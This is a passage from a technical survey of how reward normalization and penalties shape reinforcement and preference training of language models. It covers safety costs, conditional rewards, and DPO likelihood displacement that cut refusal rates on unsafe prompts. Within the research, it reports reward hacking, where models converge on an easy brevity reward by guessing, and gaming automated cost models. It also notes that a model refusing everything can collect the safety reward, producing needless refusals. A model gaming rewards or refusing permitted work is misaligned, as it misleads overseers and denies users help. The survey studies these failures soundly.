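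The experiments also included terms added after standardization, which keep their original size. Raising the upper limit on one such penalty from 0.1 to 0.5, 1 and 2 made results steadily worse. A fixed bonus of 0.5 for meeting the target worked, but a bonus of 1 made the policy collapse because it outweighed every other difference between drives. Preserving a term's size therefore lets developers control its effect, but they can also set the size too high.

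The sweep used one run per weight. Four runs at the chosen weight of 350 met the target between 66.9% and 84.0% of the time, so the 30-point drop at a weight of 1,000 is larger than the variation between seeds, but the exact peak is uncertain. The weight was a ceiling on a multiplier that adjusted itself during training, although the multiplier stayed near that ceiling for most runs. The policy was a two-layer transformer, so these results can't be used to choose the penalty for a language model.

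### Penalties in language models

*ExpThink* (2026) varied a length penalty while training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason more briefly. The penalty reduced the reward for correct answers that were too long. When the reduced reward was 0, a long correct answer received the same reward as a wrong one, and the model learned to write very short answers and became less accurate. Setting the reduced reward to 0.3 recovered some of the accuracy. Compared with the default of 0.5, a reduced reward of 0.7 raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on most benchmarks but made responses over 50% longer.

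Changing this penalty worked because it shifted where long correct answers scored between wrong answers and short correct ones, and standardization preserves these relative positions. At the harshest setting, long correct answers scored the same as wrong ones, so the reward did not distinguish a fault of style from a wrong answer even before normalization.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) tested a safety penalty most directly, using a reward model for helpfulness, R, and a separate cost model for harmfulness, C. One experiment trained language models on R − νC with seven fixed values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Values of 5 and above over-optimized harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, and values of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Values of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than a method that adjusted ν during training, lowering it once the model's average cost was within the permitted limit.

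In this sweep, a large safety weight clearly affected the model by crowding out helpfulness, as the formula for standardized sums also predicts. A developer who raised the weight from 5 to 100 and saw the model become less helpful might conclude that the effective penalty had grown twentyfold, even though the pressure against violations had hardly changed.

The *Safe RLHF* sweep cannot confirm that explanation, because it varied the weight but not the normalizer. Without standardization, a high weight would also sacrifice helpfulness, but the pressure against harm would keep growing with the weight. The cost model also gives graded scores to all answers, including acceptable ones. A high weight therefore pushes the model toward more caution even among safe answers, which a penalty applied only to violations would not do.

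In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) avoid part of this problem by applying the penalty only when the average cost exceeds a threshold. They compared a penalty weight that varied between 3 and 10 with a fixed weight of 30. With the varying weight, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) fell below the cost model's threshold. With the fixed weight, all responses did, but many lost much of their helpfulness score.

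A larger penalty may have caused the improvement, but the comparison also replaced an adaptive weight with a constant one, so the effect of penalty size remains uncertain. The scores also came from an automated cost model, and a policy can learn to score well on such a model without people judging it equally safe.

Pandit and colleagues also prove that the average cost can exceed its limit by at most ε if the weight is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. For rewards between 0 and 10 and an ε of 0.01, the guarantee requires a weight of at least 1,000. In practice they chose a moderate weight, possibly because a weight of 30 already damaged helpfulness in their experiment.

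Even small penalties can dominate when several apply at once. *RLNVR* (2025), which trains language models on unverified real-world rewards, combined penalties for echoing the prompt, repetition, lack of variety and other faults. Each penalty was at most 0.3, while typical positive rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The model began to copy its prompt and other familiar text instead of producing output that could earn rewards, apparently because anything more creative risked several penalties. Cutting the penalties by 60% to 75% restored the balance between penalties and rewards.

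This is a developer's account of a repair, not a controlled sweep, and it gives the original maximum total penalty as 0.85 in one place and 2.8 in another. The larger figure fits the reported cut, which brought the total down to 0.85. Either way, the penalties were comparable in size to the rewards, and the model responded strongly to them. The developer recommends keeping the combined penalties below half of a typical positive reward. This is sensible for faults that many acceptable answers share, but it would be a poor rule for a true prohibition.

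None of these experiments varies a safety penalty and the normalizer together. That would require training the same language model with at least two penalty sizes, each with and without the division, over several seeds, and counting violations in a large sample of answers. Moderate penalties would be enough. In the running example at β = 1, penalties of 1 and 10 should produce very different violation rates without standardization and the same rate with it.

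## Experiments that normalize the penalty separately

Developers can keep dividing by the standard deviation and still control how heavily a violation counts if they standardize the helpfulness reward R and the cost C separately and apply the weight λ afterwards, as Girgis and colleagues do:

advantage = Z_R − λ·Z_C

The table uses the earlier group of eight completions. Seven are harmless answers with helpfulness rewards from −0.3 to 0.3, and the eighth is a violation with a helpfulness reward of 0. C is 1 for the violation and 0 for the rest.

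| λ | Violation, summed first | Violation, standardized separately | Gap between best and worst harmless answer, summed first | The same, standardized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.30 | −2.65 | 1.58 | 3.21 |
| 10 | −2.64 | −26.5 | 0.18 | 3.21 |
| 1,000 | −2.65 | −2,646 | 0.0018 | 3.21 |

Separate standardization preserves the chosen weight and the differences between harmless answers, but it still discards the raw size of the cost. If developers leave λ at 1 and set C to 1,000 for a violation, Z_C is still 2.65. Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling any single reward never changes which outputs are preferred under separate standardization. Developers therefore have to express severity through the weights. If one cost covers both curses and nerve-agent instructions, a group's only violation gets the same Z_C whichever it is, so each kind of violation needs its own cost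 and weight.

Groups in which every response is a violation remain a problem, because every Z_C is 0 and Z_R is still highest for the most helpful set of instructions.

### Equal influence for every reward

MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues introduced in September 2025, standardizes each reward separately and adds the results. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, regardless of its variance. The researchers tested the method on a simulated choice among 50 options with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO improved all three, while GRPO and mean subtraction alone improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all.

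They also trained models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's readability score for Japanese rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but the model eventually stopped using Japanese characters. A judge model rated its output better than the original model's only 35.6% of the time. The figure was 42.6% with mean subtraction alone and 68.8% with MO-GRPO, which also came first in the other four combinations of model and language.

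Giving each reward equal influence works well for accuracy and readability, since both matter and neither has a natural unit, but less well for a prohibition, because a violation should outweigh ordinary faults. It can also increase the influence of a minor term. In Wang's household tasks, MO-GRPO would have given the tiny foresight bonus as much influence as success in every group where both varied.

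### GDPO

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, adds weights to this scheme. In the earlier example of two completions, GRPO gives advantages of ±0.71 whether the total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO also gives ±0.71 for a single reward, but it gives ±1.41 if the 2 comes from two separate rewards worth 1 each. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that summing rewards before normalizing them gives every mix with the same total the same advantage, while normalizing them separately usually gives the mixes different advantages.

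Suppose one completion is helpful but unsafe and the other is safe but unhelpful. If helpfulness and safety have equal weights, the rewards cancel and both completions get an advantage of zero under either GRPO or GDPO. If the developers raise the weight of safety to 1.1, the advantages become ±0.71 under GRPO and ±0.07 under GDPO, with the safe completion favored in both cases. In a group of two, only the GDPO advantages reflect how much more the developers value safety.

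GDPO then standardizes the combined advantages again, over the whole batch, to keep their scale stable as developers add rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. But the step also divides all the advantages by a shared denominator again. In the earlier batch of 64 groups with a single violation, raising λ from 10 to 1,000 changes the violation's final advantage from −16.5 to −21.2 and shrinks the gap between the best and worst harmless answers in every group from 2.0 to 0.026. The effect of a very large weight in GDPO therefore saturates much as that of a very large penalty does under ordinary batch standardization.

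Liu and colleagues first tested the method on tool calling, where a model must request the right software function in the right format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. The results are averages over five runs with Qwen2.5-Instruct models:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
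| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Removing the division had solved the problem for Wang's agents, but here it left the model unable to learn the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible reason is that the format reward had a much smaller range than the correctness reward, so it needed the division to amplify it when all the answers in a group were equally wrong.

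In the mathematics experiments, the models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, all three models were more accurate after training with GDPO than with GRPO, by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points, and exceeded the limit less often. But with either method, all three were less accurate than before training. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, while its share of overlong answers fell from 85.6% to 2.1% and 0.2%. The models learned to keep within the length limit in about 100 steps, partly at the expense of accuracy.

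*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs and lessons, lists four runs with GDPO variants, none of which beat a baseline that kept correctness dominant. It concludes that normalizing every reward separately dilutes the correctness signal. One of the four ran out of memory and another was unstable, so the logs are weak evidence about the method.

### When weights do not set priorities

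Normalizing each reward separately preserves its weight in the advantage, but the weight may still not produce the intended behavior. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, keeping the correctness weight at 1, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the length constraint.

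They then made the length reward conditional, so that a short answer earned it only if it was also correct. For DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, this had a much larger effect:

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary length reward | Accuracy, conditional length reward | Overlong answers, ordinary | Overlong answers, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

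With GDPO and the conditional reward, the model finally exceeded its original 55.4%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects, with lower weights steadily producing more overlong answers.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) explain why training tends to favor the easier reward. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity reward but is never correct, while a worked solution is correct 90% of the time but never brief. If both rewards are worth 1, guessing earns 1 and solving earns 0.9 on average. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that training then converges on guessing, even if the policy initially strongly favors worked solutions. The result also covers MO-GRPO.

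In the experiments with language models, lowering the weight of the easy reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Giving credit for brevity only to correct answers worked better. With Qwen3-4B, the chance of solving a problem in four attempts was 58.1%, compared with 22.0% when the rewards were added together, and responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

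In safety training, refusing is often the easy way to earn a reward, because a model that refuses everything earns the safety reward every time. Treating safety and helpfulness equally could therefore produce needless refusals as readily as violations.

### Constrained GRPO in a gridworld

Constrained GRPO, which Girgis and colleagues published in February 2026, replaces fixed weights with limits on how often each kind of violation may occur. Training raises a constraint's weight while its violations exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below it. The weights of the reward and all constraints sum to 1. Girgis and colleagues compared two versions, one that sums rewards and costs before standardizing and one that standardizes each separately.

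The simplest test was a 10-by-10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares were lava, and the agent was penalized for stepping on one or for letting its battery fall below 10%. Each violation rate had a limit of 1%. Over five random seeds, the summed version drove both rates close to zero early in training, although the learned weights were small. The summed version was also less stable. With separate standardization, violations rose toward the limits and the agent learned the main task better.

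The summed version thus enforced the constraints too strongly rather than erasing them. A sweep of fixed weights showed the same pattern. When the researchers summed before standardizing, even a lava weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to the minimum. Standardizing separately gave them gradual control, and the agent reached its goal more often.

The running example suggests why. If all eight attempts reach the goal and one touches lava, summing the reward and penalty before standardizing gives that attempt a value of −2.65 at any positive penalty weight, while standardizing them separately gives it −0.0265 at a weight of 0.01.

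A developer who wanted no lava visits might prefer the summed version's violation rate. The separate version allowed more violations because its limit permitted them, and a 1% violation rate would be far too high for nerve-agent instructions. But the summed version gave developers little control over enforcement, which was nearly the same at every weight above zero.

### Constrained GRPO in driving

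Girgis and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan four-second car trajectories. The constraints were to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The main reward combined progress, comfort and similar qualities.

The benchmark multiplies the average of these qualities by a factor that becomes zero after any serious violation, such as running a red light. The researchers also used this score directly as a reward, so the factor acts as a hard gate. Stage 1 uses real scenes, and Stage 2 uses synthetic scenes in which the car often starts in a poor position.

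| Training | Stage 1 score | Stage 2 score | Stayed in drivable area, Stage 1 | Progress, Stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| GRPO, hard gate | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| GRPO, fixed weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 | 64.3% | 0.967 |
| GRPO, fixed weights, separate | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| GRPO, learned weights, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
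| GRPO, learned weights, separate | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |
| PPO, learned weights | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 0.721 |

The fixed weights in the table gave 80% of the total to staying in the drivable area, yet compliance fell below its starting level in both versions. It fell much further when the trainer summed the rewards before normalizing them.

With learned weights, the summed version gave the drivable-area constraint a weight close to the maximum of 1, but compliance stayed below the 99% target throughout training. Progress kept rising for much of the run even though its weight was close to zero. With separate standardization, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps, and progress fell as its weight fell. The collision weight rose sharply when collisions became more common around step 2,500.

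The same mechanism can produce both this failure and the gridworld result, although they look like opposites. Suppose the constraint has a weight of 0.99 and progress has a weight of 0.01. In a group where no trajectory leaves the drivable area, or where all of them do, only progress varies. Summing the terms before normalizing then gives progress its full effect, 100 times what its weight implies. The lightly weighted term was the cost in the gridworld, so the agent became too cautious, but it was the reward in driving, so the car went too fast for its constraints.

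Girgis and colleagues do not report the spread across seeds for the driving runs, so the difference between 0.774 and 0.743 is weak evidence by itself. They also tested equal fixed weights, and separate standardization scored higher in all three pairs of runs at both stages, which is more convincing. But even the best GRPO model left the drivable area in 7% of Stage 1 scenes, and PPO with learned weights had fewer collisions. That PPO run used a value function with a separate output for the reward and each constraint.

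On GSM8K math problems, Girgis and colleagues treated correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints and brevity as the main reward:

| Model size | GDPO | Learned weights, summed first | Learned weights, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The last two columns differ only in the order of summing and standardizing, so comparing them best isolates the effect of that order, while the comparison with GDPO also involves learned weights. At the largest size, GDPO's answers averaged 127 tokens, half the length of the separate version's, because the model had again optimized for brevity at the expense of correctness.

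*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the same method to a robot arm that must avoid obstacles. On its main simulated benchmark, the robot finished 53.3% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. On one task, collision-free success was 38% when the safety cost had a starting weight of 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The weight evidently still matters after separate standardization, although the highest value mainly made the robot fail at the task. Of the successful attempts, 83% were free of collisions at the lowest weight and 72% at the highest.

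### Conditional rewards and hard gates

GDPO's conditional reward and the driving benchmark's hard gate both withhold credit after a failure, but only the conditional reward helped. Eight completions to a dangerous prompt can illustrate the difference: four refusals, two detailed violations and two vague ones. Safety is 1 for the refusals and 0 for the violations. Helpfulness is 1 for the detailed violations and 0 for everything else.

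| Method | Refusals | Detailed violations | Vague violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, then standardize | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Standardize separately, equal weights | +0.42 | +0.73 | −1.58 |
| Hard gate: safety × helpfulness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional: safety, plus helpfulness if safe | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The conditional reward withholds only the helpfulness reward, so a refusal still receives 1 for being safe. The hard gate has no separate safety reward, so a refusal that scores zero for helpfulness receives the same reward as a violation. A group containing only such refusals and violations therefore provides no training signal.

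The driving gate was less extreme, because a safe trajectory still earned points for comfort and progress. But it combined several constraints, so a car that left the road and drove in the wrong direction got zero even after correcting one of those faults. Girgis and colleagues attribute the gate's poor result to this loss of information. GDPO's condition had only one requirement, correctness. The model already met it on many problems, and correctness kept its own reward throughout.

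The driving results are not strong evidence for soft penalties in general. The hard gate scored 0.612, higher than three of the four runs with fixed-weight soft penalties and only slightly below the fourth. The clear improvement came from learning the weights during training. Group standardization can't fully explain the gate's failure, since PPO with the same gated reward reached only 0.589.

A gate can also work better than a soft penalty. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a model to write reusable solvers and compared a gate that collapsed the reward for infeasible solutions with a soft penalty that subtracted 0.15 per violation. The soft penalty gave a lower average pass rate over three seeds. It can give a higher reward for breaking a rule, since a solution that scores 1 with one violation gets 0.85, more than a valid solution that scores 0.8.

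Gates seem to work best when the requirement has a clear yes-or-no answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that when the task reward was continuous, gating a length penalty at various reward thresholds gave worse results and overly short responses. Multiplying the reward by a smooth length factor avoided both problems. The paper shows that the two approaches are equivalent when rewards are 0 or 1.

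Developers can also combine gates with separate normalization. In *SLIC* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues trained a model to design amplifier circuits. A circuit that doesn't amplify may use very little power, so the reward gives no credit for low power unless the circuit has positive gain. The trainer then standardizes validity and performance separately. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model met all specifications in 87.1% of attempts on familiar circuit types, though the simulator-guided search used in training also contributed to this result. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which trains an agent-safety model with GDPO, sets all three rewards to zero if a response omits its analysis. This gate carries little risk because a model can easily learn to include an analysis.

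### Preserving the order of priorities

In the example with four refusals, separate standardization with equal weights ranks a detailed violation above a refusal. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, call this a priority inversion. Their method, PAPO, standardizes the primary and secondary rewards separately to get A₁ and A₂. If these have the same sign, it adds them, with a weight α on the secondary one. If they conflict, it uses

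A₁ · (1 − tanh(α|A₂| / |A₁|))

The factor in parentheses lies between 0 and 1, so the secondary reward can shrink the primary advantage but never reverse its sign. The method then standardizes the results within the group, which can change their signs but not their order. Every completion whose primary advantage is positive therefore ranks above every one whose primary advantage is negative.

With α = 1, this gives the refusals +0.77, the detailed violations +0.13 and the vague ones −1.67. The order is right, but training still reinforces the detailed violations because their score is slightly positive. This happens because the final standardization subtracts the group's average, which the vague violations pull below the detailed violations' score. Halving α changes the +0.13 to −0.32.

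Yuan and colleagues argue that smaller secondary weights make inversions rarer but can't rule them out. That is true when the primary reward is graded, because its standardized values can be arbitrarily close to zero. When the primary reward is a yes-or-no safety label, a large enough fixed weight on safety does rule them out. In a group of eight, standardized helpfulness is never more than 2.65 from zero, and standardized safety is at least 0.38 from zero if the group contains both safe answers and violations. In such a group, any safety weight above 7 therefore gives every violation a negative combined score and every safe answer a positive one. At a weight of 8, the refusals in the example get +7.4 and the detailed violations get −6.3.

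PAPO gave the best accuracy of the methods compared. Qwen3-8B trained with PAPO averaged 59.9% on six math benchmarks, compared with 51.0% for GRPO, 50.9% for GDPO and 53.4% before training. PAPO also kept more answers within the length limit than GRPO or GDPO. On a tool-use benchmark, PAPO reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 87.7% for GRPO and 86.9% for GDPO. GDPO's earlier advantage over GRPO did not appear in either test.

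Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that take images as input, with safety as the primary reward and helpfulness as the secondary one. They report that safety improved while helpfulness stayed high. But they designed PAPO partly to retain distinctions that a gate would remove, such as which of several wrong answers is shorter. Under a prohibition, PAPO would likewise distinguish more helpful violations from less helpful ones. If all eight completions violate the prohibition, every A₁ is 0 and the formula adds the secondary advantage in full, so training reinforces the most helpful violation. A conditional reward would give all eight an advantage of zero.

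## Experiments in which preference training raised harmful outputs

DPO's loss can fall while a violation becomes more common. In October 2024, Razin and colleagues showed that this happens in real models, including models they were training only to refuse. They use the term likelihood displacement for a drop in the preferred answer's probability during training. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

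### One prompt and two words

Earlier explanations attributed displacement to long answers or interference between training pairs. To rule out both, Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement about whether the ends justify the means, and the model had to answer whether it would say it. Each model had a short round of imitation training, then 100 steps of DPO. The researchers repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of answer words.

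| Model | Preferred word over rejected word | Fall in the preferred word's probability | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
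| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

When the two words were opposites, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as lowercase "yes". When the two words meant nearly the same thing, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning.

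The table gives the largest fall between any two steps of a run, and the damage could be temporary. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points of probability after five steps, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 90 points instead. IPO produced the same reversal in this model. Without the round of imitation training, the preferred word still lost probability in every model, but only Gemma-2B shifted noticeably toward an opposite meaning.

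### Why similar answers fall together

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. Suppose training should make "No" more likely than "Never":

1. The update moves the hidden embedding toward the vector for "No" and away from the vector for "Never", so it moves along the difference between them.
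2. Whatever the two vectors have in common, presumably including negation, cancels out of that difference.
3. Every token's score changes according to how well its vector lines up with the difference. "No" gains little, and an unrelated or opposite word may gain more.
4. Probabilities sum to 1, so "No" becomes less likely if other likely words gain more than it does.

In Gemma-2B, the component of the difference along "No" had a length of 0.16, and the component perpendicular to it had a length of 3.14. Almost all of the movement was therefore in directions that did not promote "No".

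The preferred word can lose probability because training changes the hidden embedding that all the words share. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a test with one prompt and one-word responses, the preferred word cannot lose probability if training leaves that embedding fixed and changes only the words' own vectors.

The same thing can happen with whole refusals. Two refusals that differ by a few words produce similar hidden embeddings at many positions, so an update that makes the rejected one less likely tends to make the preferred one less likely too. The lost probability moves to other responses, and on a dangerous prompt the main alternative to refusing is complying. The theory is better at predicting when a preferred answer will lose probability than at predicting what will replace it.

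### The CHES score

From this analysis Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how much a pair is likely to cause displacement, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model produces just before each token of the winner, and H_l the same sum for the loser. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

The first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large when the model represents the two answers similarly. The second is the squared length of the preferred answer's sum, which reflects how much the update toward that answer raises its probability. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability.

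The earlier example with two weights, one for apology and one for directness, shows why. The brief refusal had features (3, 1) and the rambling one had (4, 0). Their inner product is 12 and the brief refusal's squared length is 10, so CHES is 12 − 10 = 2, which is how much the update lowered the brief refusal's log-score. If the dispreferred response had been the nerve-agent instructions, with features (0, 2), CHES would have been 2 − 10 = −8, and the update would have raised the brief refusal's log-score by 8.

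In a real network, the CHES score is an approximation. The full formula gives each pair of token positions its own coefficient, but CHES sets every coefficient to 1, even though up to 31% of them were negative on average in the models tested.

The CHES score predicted displacement, the fall in the probability of preferred answers during training, well on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Razin and colleagues ranked the dataset's answer pairs by CHES score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring group. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted the falls.

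One weakness of the score is that hidden embeddings nearly always point in broadly the same direction, so a long rejected response scores high just for being long. The researchers therefore used a version with averages instead of sums for the safety experiments.

### The refusal test

The main experiment used SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe prompts, of which 435 were usable. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always beat a compliant answer, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then ran one pass of DPO over 85% of the prompts, or about 370 pairs and a dozen updates.

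Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training can't explain these results.

More than 70% of the preference pairs contained two refusals. In one pair, both responses were refusals by Llama, in slightly different words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama wrote the email after it was trained to prefer one refusal over the other.

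Razin and colleagues found that refusal rates fell about as much when they trained only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, as when they trained on the full dataset. SafeDPO, which discards pairs of unsafe answers, would remove only the pairs of compliant answers.

The 41-point drop shows what can happen, but it may not be typical. The dataset was small, and the researchers used the largest learning rate they tried that still left the loss lower at the end of training than at the start. They say they don't claim the effect is universal.

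### What prevented the drop

Razin and colleagues tested three remedies: adding an imitation loss on the preferred answer, replacing the model's own answers with human-labeled ones from other models, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

| Training | Change in log-probability of preferred answers, Gemma | The same, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59 | −48 | Fell sharply |
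| With an imitation loss | +20 | +29 | No drop |
| On human-labeled pairs | +55 | +25 | No drop |
| On the 5% with the lowest scores | −46 | −28 | Rose, by more than with the imitation loss |

The fall of 28 in the last row means that the preferred wording became about a trillion times less likely, yet the models refused more often. The probability must have gone largely to other refusals. The imitation loss made the preferred wordings much more likely but increased the refusal rate less. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is therefore a poor guide to harm, and developers need to count how often the model refuses.

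Filtering also discarded most of the pairs. It left about 18, mostly ones with a clear contrast between refusing and complying, and refusals fell again once the researchers kept more than 15%. Training on so few pairs changes a model less in any case, and the comparison didn't include a random 5% of the pairs to control for that. Training on the human-labeled pairs has a similar complication, because it used a learning rate five times lower.

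*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) disputes the need to discard difficult pairs. Its method keeps them and presents the data in a planned order. On Llama-3-8B trained with UltraFeedback, it outperformed both DPO-Positive and an added imitation loss. The test measured general quality, so it doesn't settle whether the pairs of refusals in a safety dataset are worth keeping.

### Later experiments on safety

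There seems to be no published repeat of the refusal test on a larger model. Related experiments give mixed results.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ran DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena and measured refusals of harmful prompts before and after. The refusal rate fell by 9.1 percentage points overall in one model and by 6.8 in a version whose late pretraining included safety material. The result held across three random seeds, but displacement may not be the cause, since people who vote for the more helpful answer may be rewarding compliance.

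In other cases DPO did too little. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO to stop a small Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. After one attempt, which used the model's own samples, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly but still refused none of 16 held-out requests. The paper attributes this to DPO comparing two complete texts, whereas the first token largely determines whether the model refuses. *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that preference training modestly increased refusals of attacks on models that use external tools. No model refused more than 35% of the attacks before preference training, and none refused more than 47% after DPO or SafeDPO.

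Razin and colleagues had trained on answers sampled from the model itself, but *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that such data gave the lowest rate of successful harmful requests in all six models tested. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained these models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 safety prompts and used GPT-4o to judge whether harmful requests succeeded. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 16% when both answers came from the model and a reward model picked the best and worst of several. It was 56% when GPT-4o had written the preferred answers and 64% when they came from the original human-labeled dataset.

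The selection method probably explains much of the difference from the refusal test. The best and worst of several samples are likely to differ more than two random samples, and most samples in Razin and colleagues' data were refusals. But pairs of moderate contrast worked best. When GPT-4o's answers were the winners, a simple classifier could separate winners from losers almost perfectly. DPO's loss dropped to near zero within a few steps without making the model safe, apparently because the models had learned to recognize a writing style.

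One limit is that the paper's safety tables have no figures from before DPO, so they show which data worked better but not whether DPO helped. Another is that choosing from the answers of eleven models did as well or better in all six cases on a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

### Harmless and useful displacement

On ordinary tasks, the probability a model gives to preferred answers can fall without its outputs getting worse. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a third loss. Models that gave the preferred answers higher probability did not reliably win more comparisons. A slightly lower probability tended to make outputs more varied and improve results on new prompts. Very large gaps in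 probability between preferred and rejected answers hurt performance, especially after 1,000 steps.

Longer training can also make a model's outputs worse. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. After one pass through the data, the trained model's summaries won 51.8% of comparisons with the original model's, even though many preferred summaries had become less likely. After four passes, its summaries won 34.7%. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in each later pass.

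The same paper proposes SquaredPO, a loss that divides β by each answer's current probability relative to the reference policy, so the coefficient grows as a preferred answer becomes less likely. With this loss, only 4.2% of the summaries that had been losing probability kept losing it, and the win rate stayed near 51% after four passes. Overtraining could have caused both the displacement and the poorer summaries, so it is uncertain whether the displacement made the summaries worse.

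Some reports of displacement describe a milder effect. In *ACPO* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, DPO first raised the implicit reward of preferred answers and then lowered it to about +2. Those answers were still more likely than under the reference policy.

Harm can also occur without displacement. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The data omitted the model's most likely answer, which was not a preferred one. DPO made both the correct answers and the omitted answer more likely.

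None of these studies estimates how often displacement does harm. The outcome seems to depend on how many acceptable answers remain to take up the lost probability. There are many good ways to summarize a Reddit post, but *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* attributes DPO's tendency to weaken mathematical reasoning to the small number of correct answers a math problem has.

### Displacement in GRPO

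The problem also occurs when the training answers are sampled from the current policy. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues made one GRPO update on each of many math questions, resetting the model each time, and measured how the probability of the correct answers changed. Some probabilities rose very little and others fell. Many rose several times as much when the researchers ignored the wrong answers.

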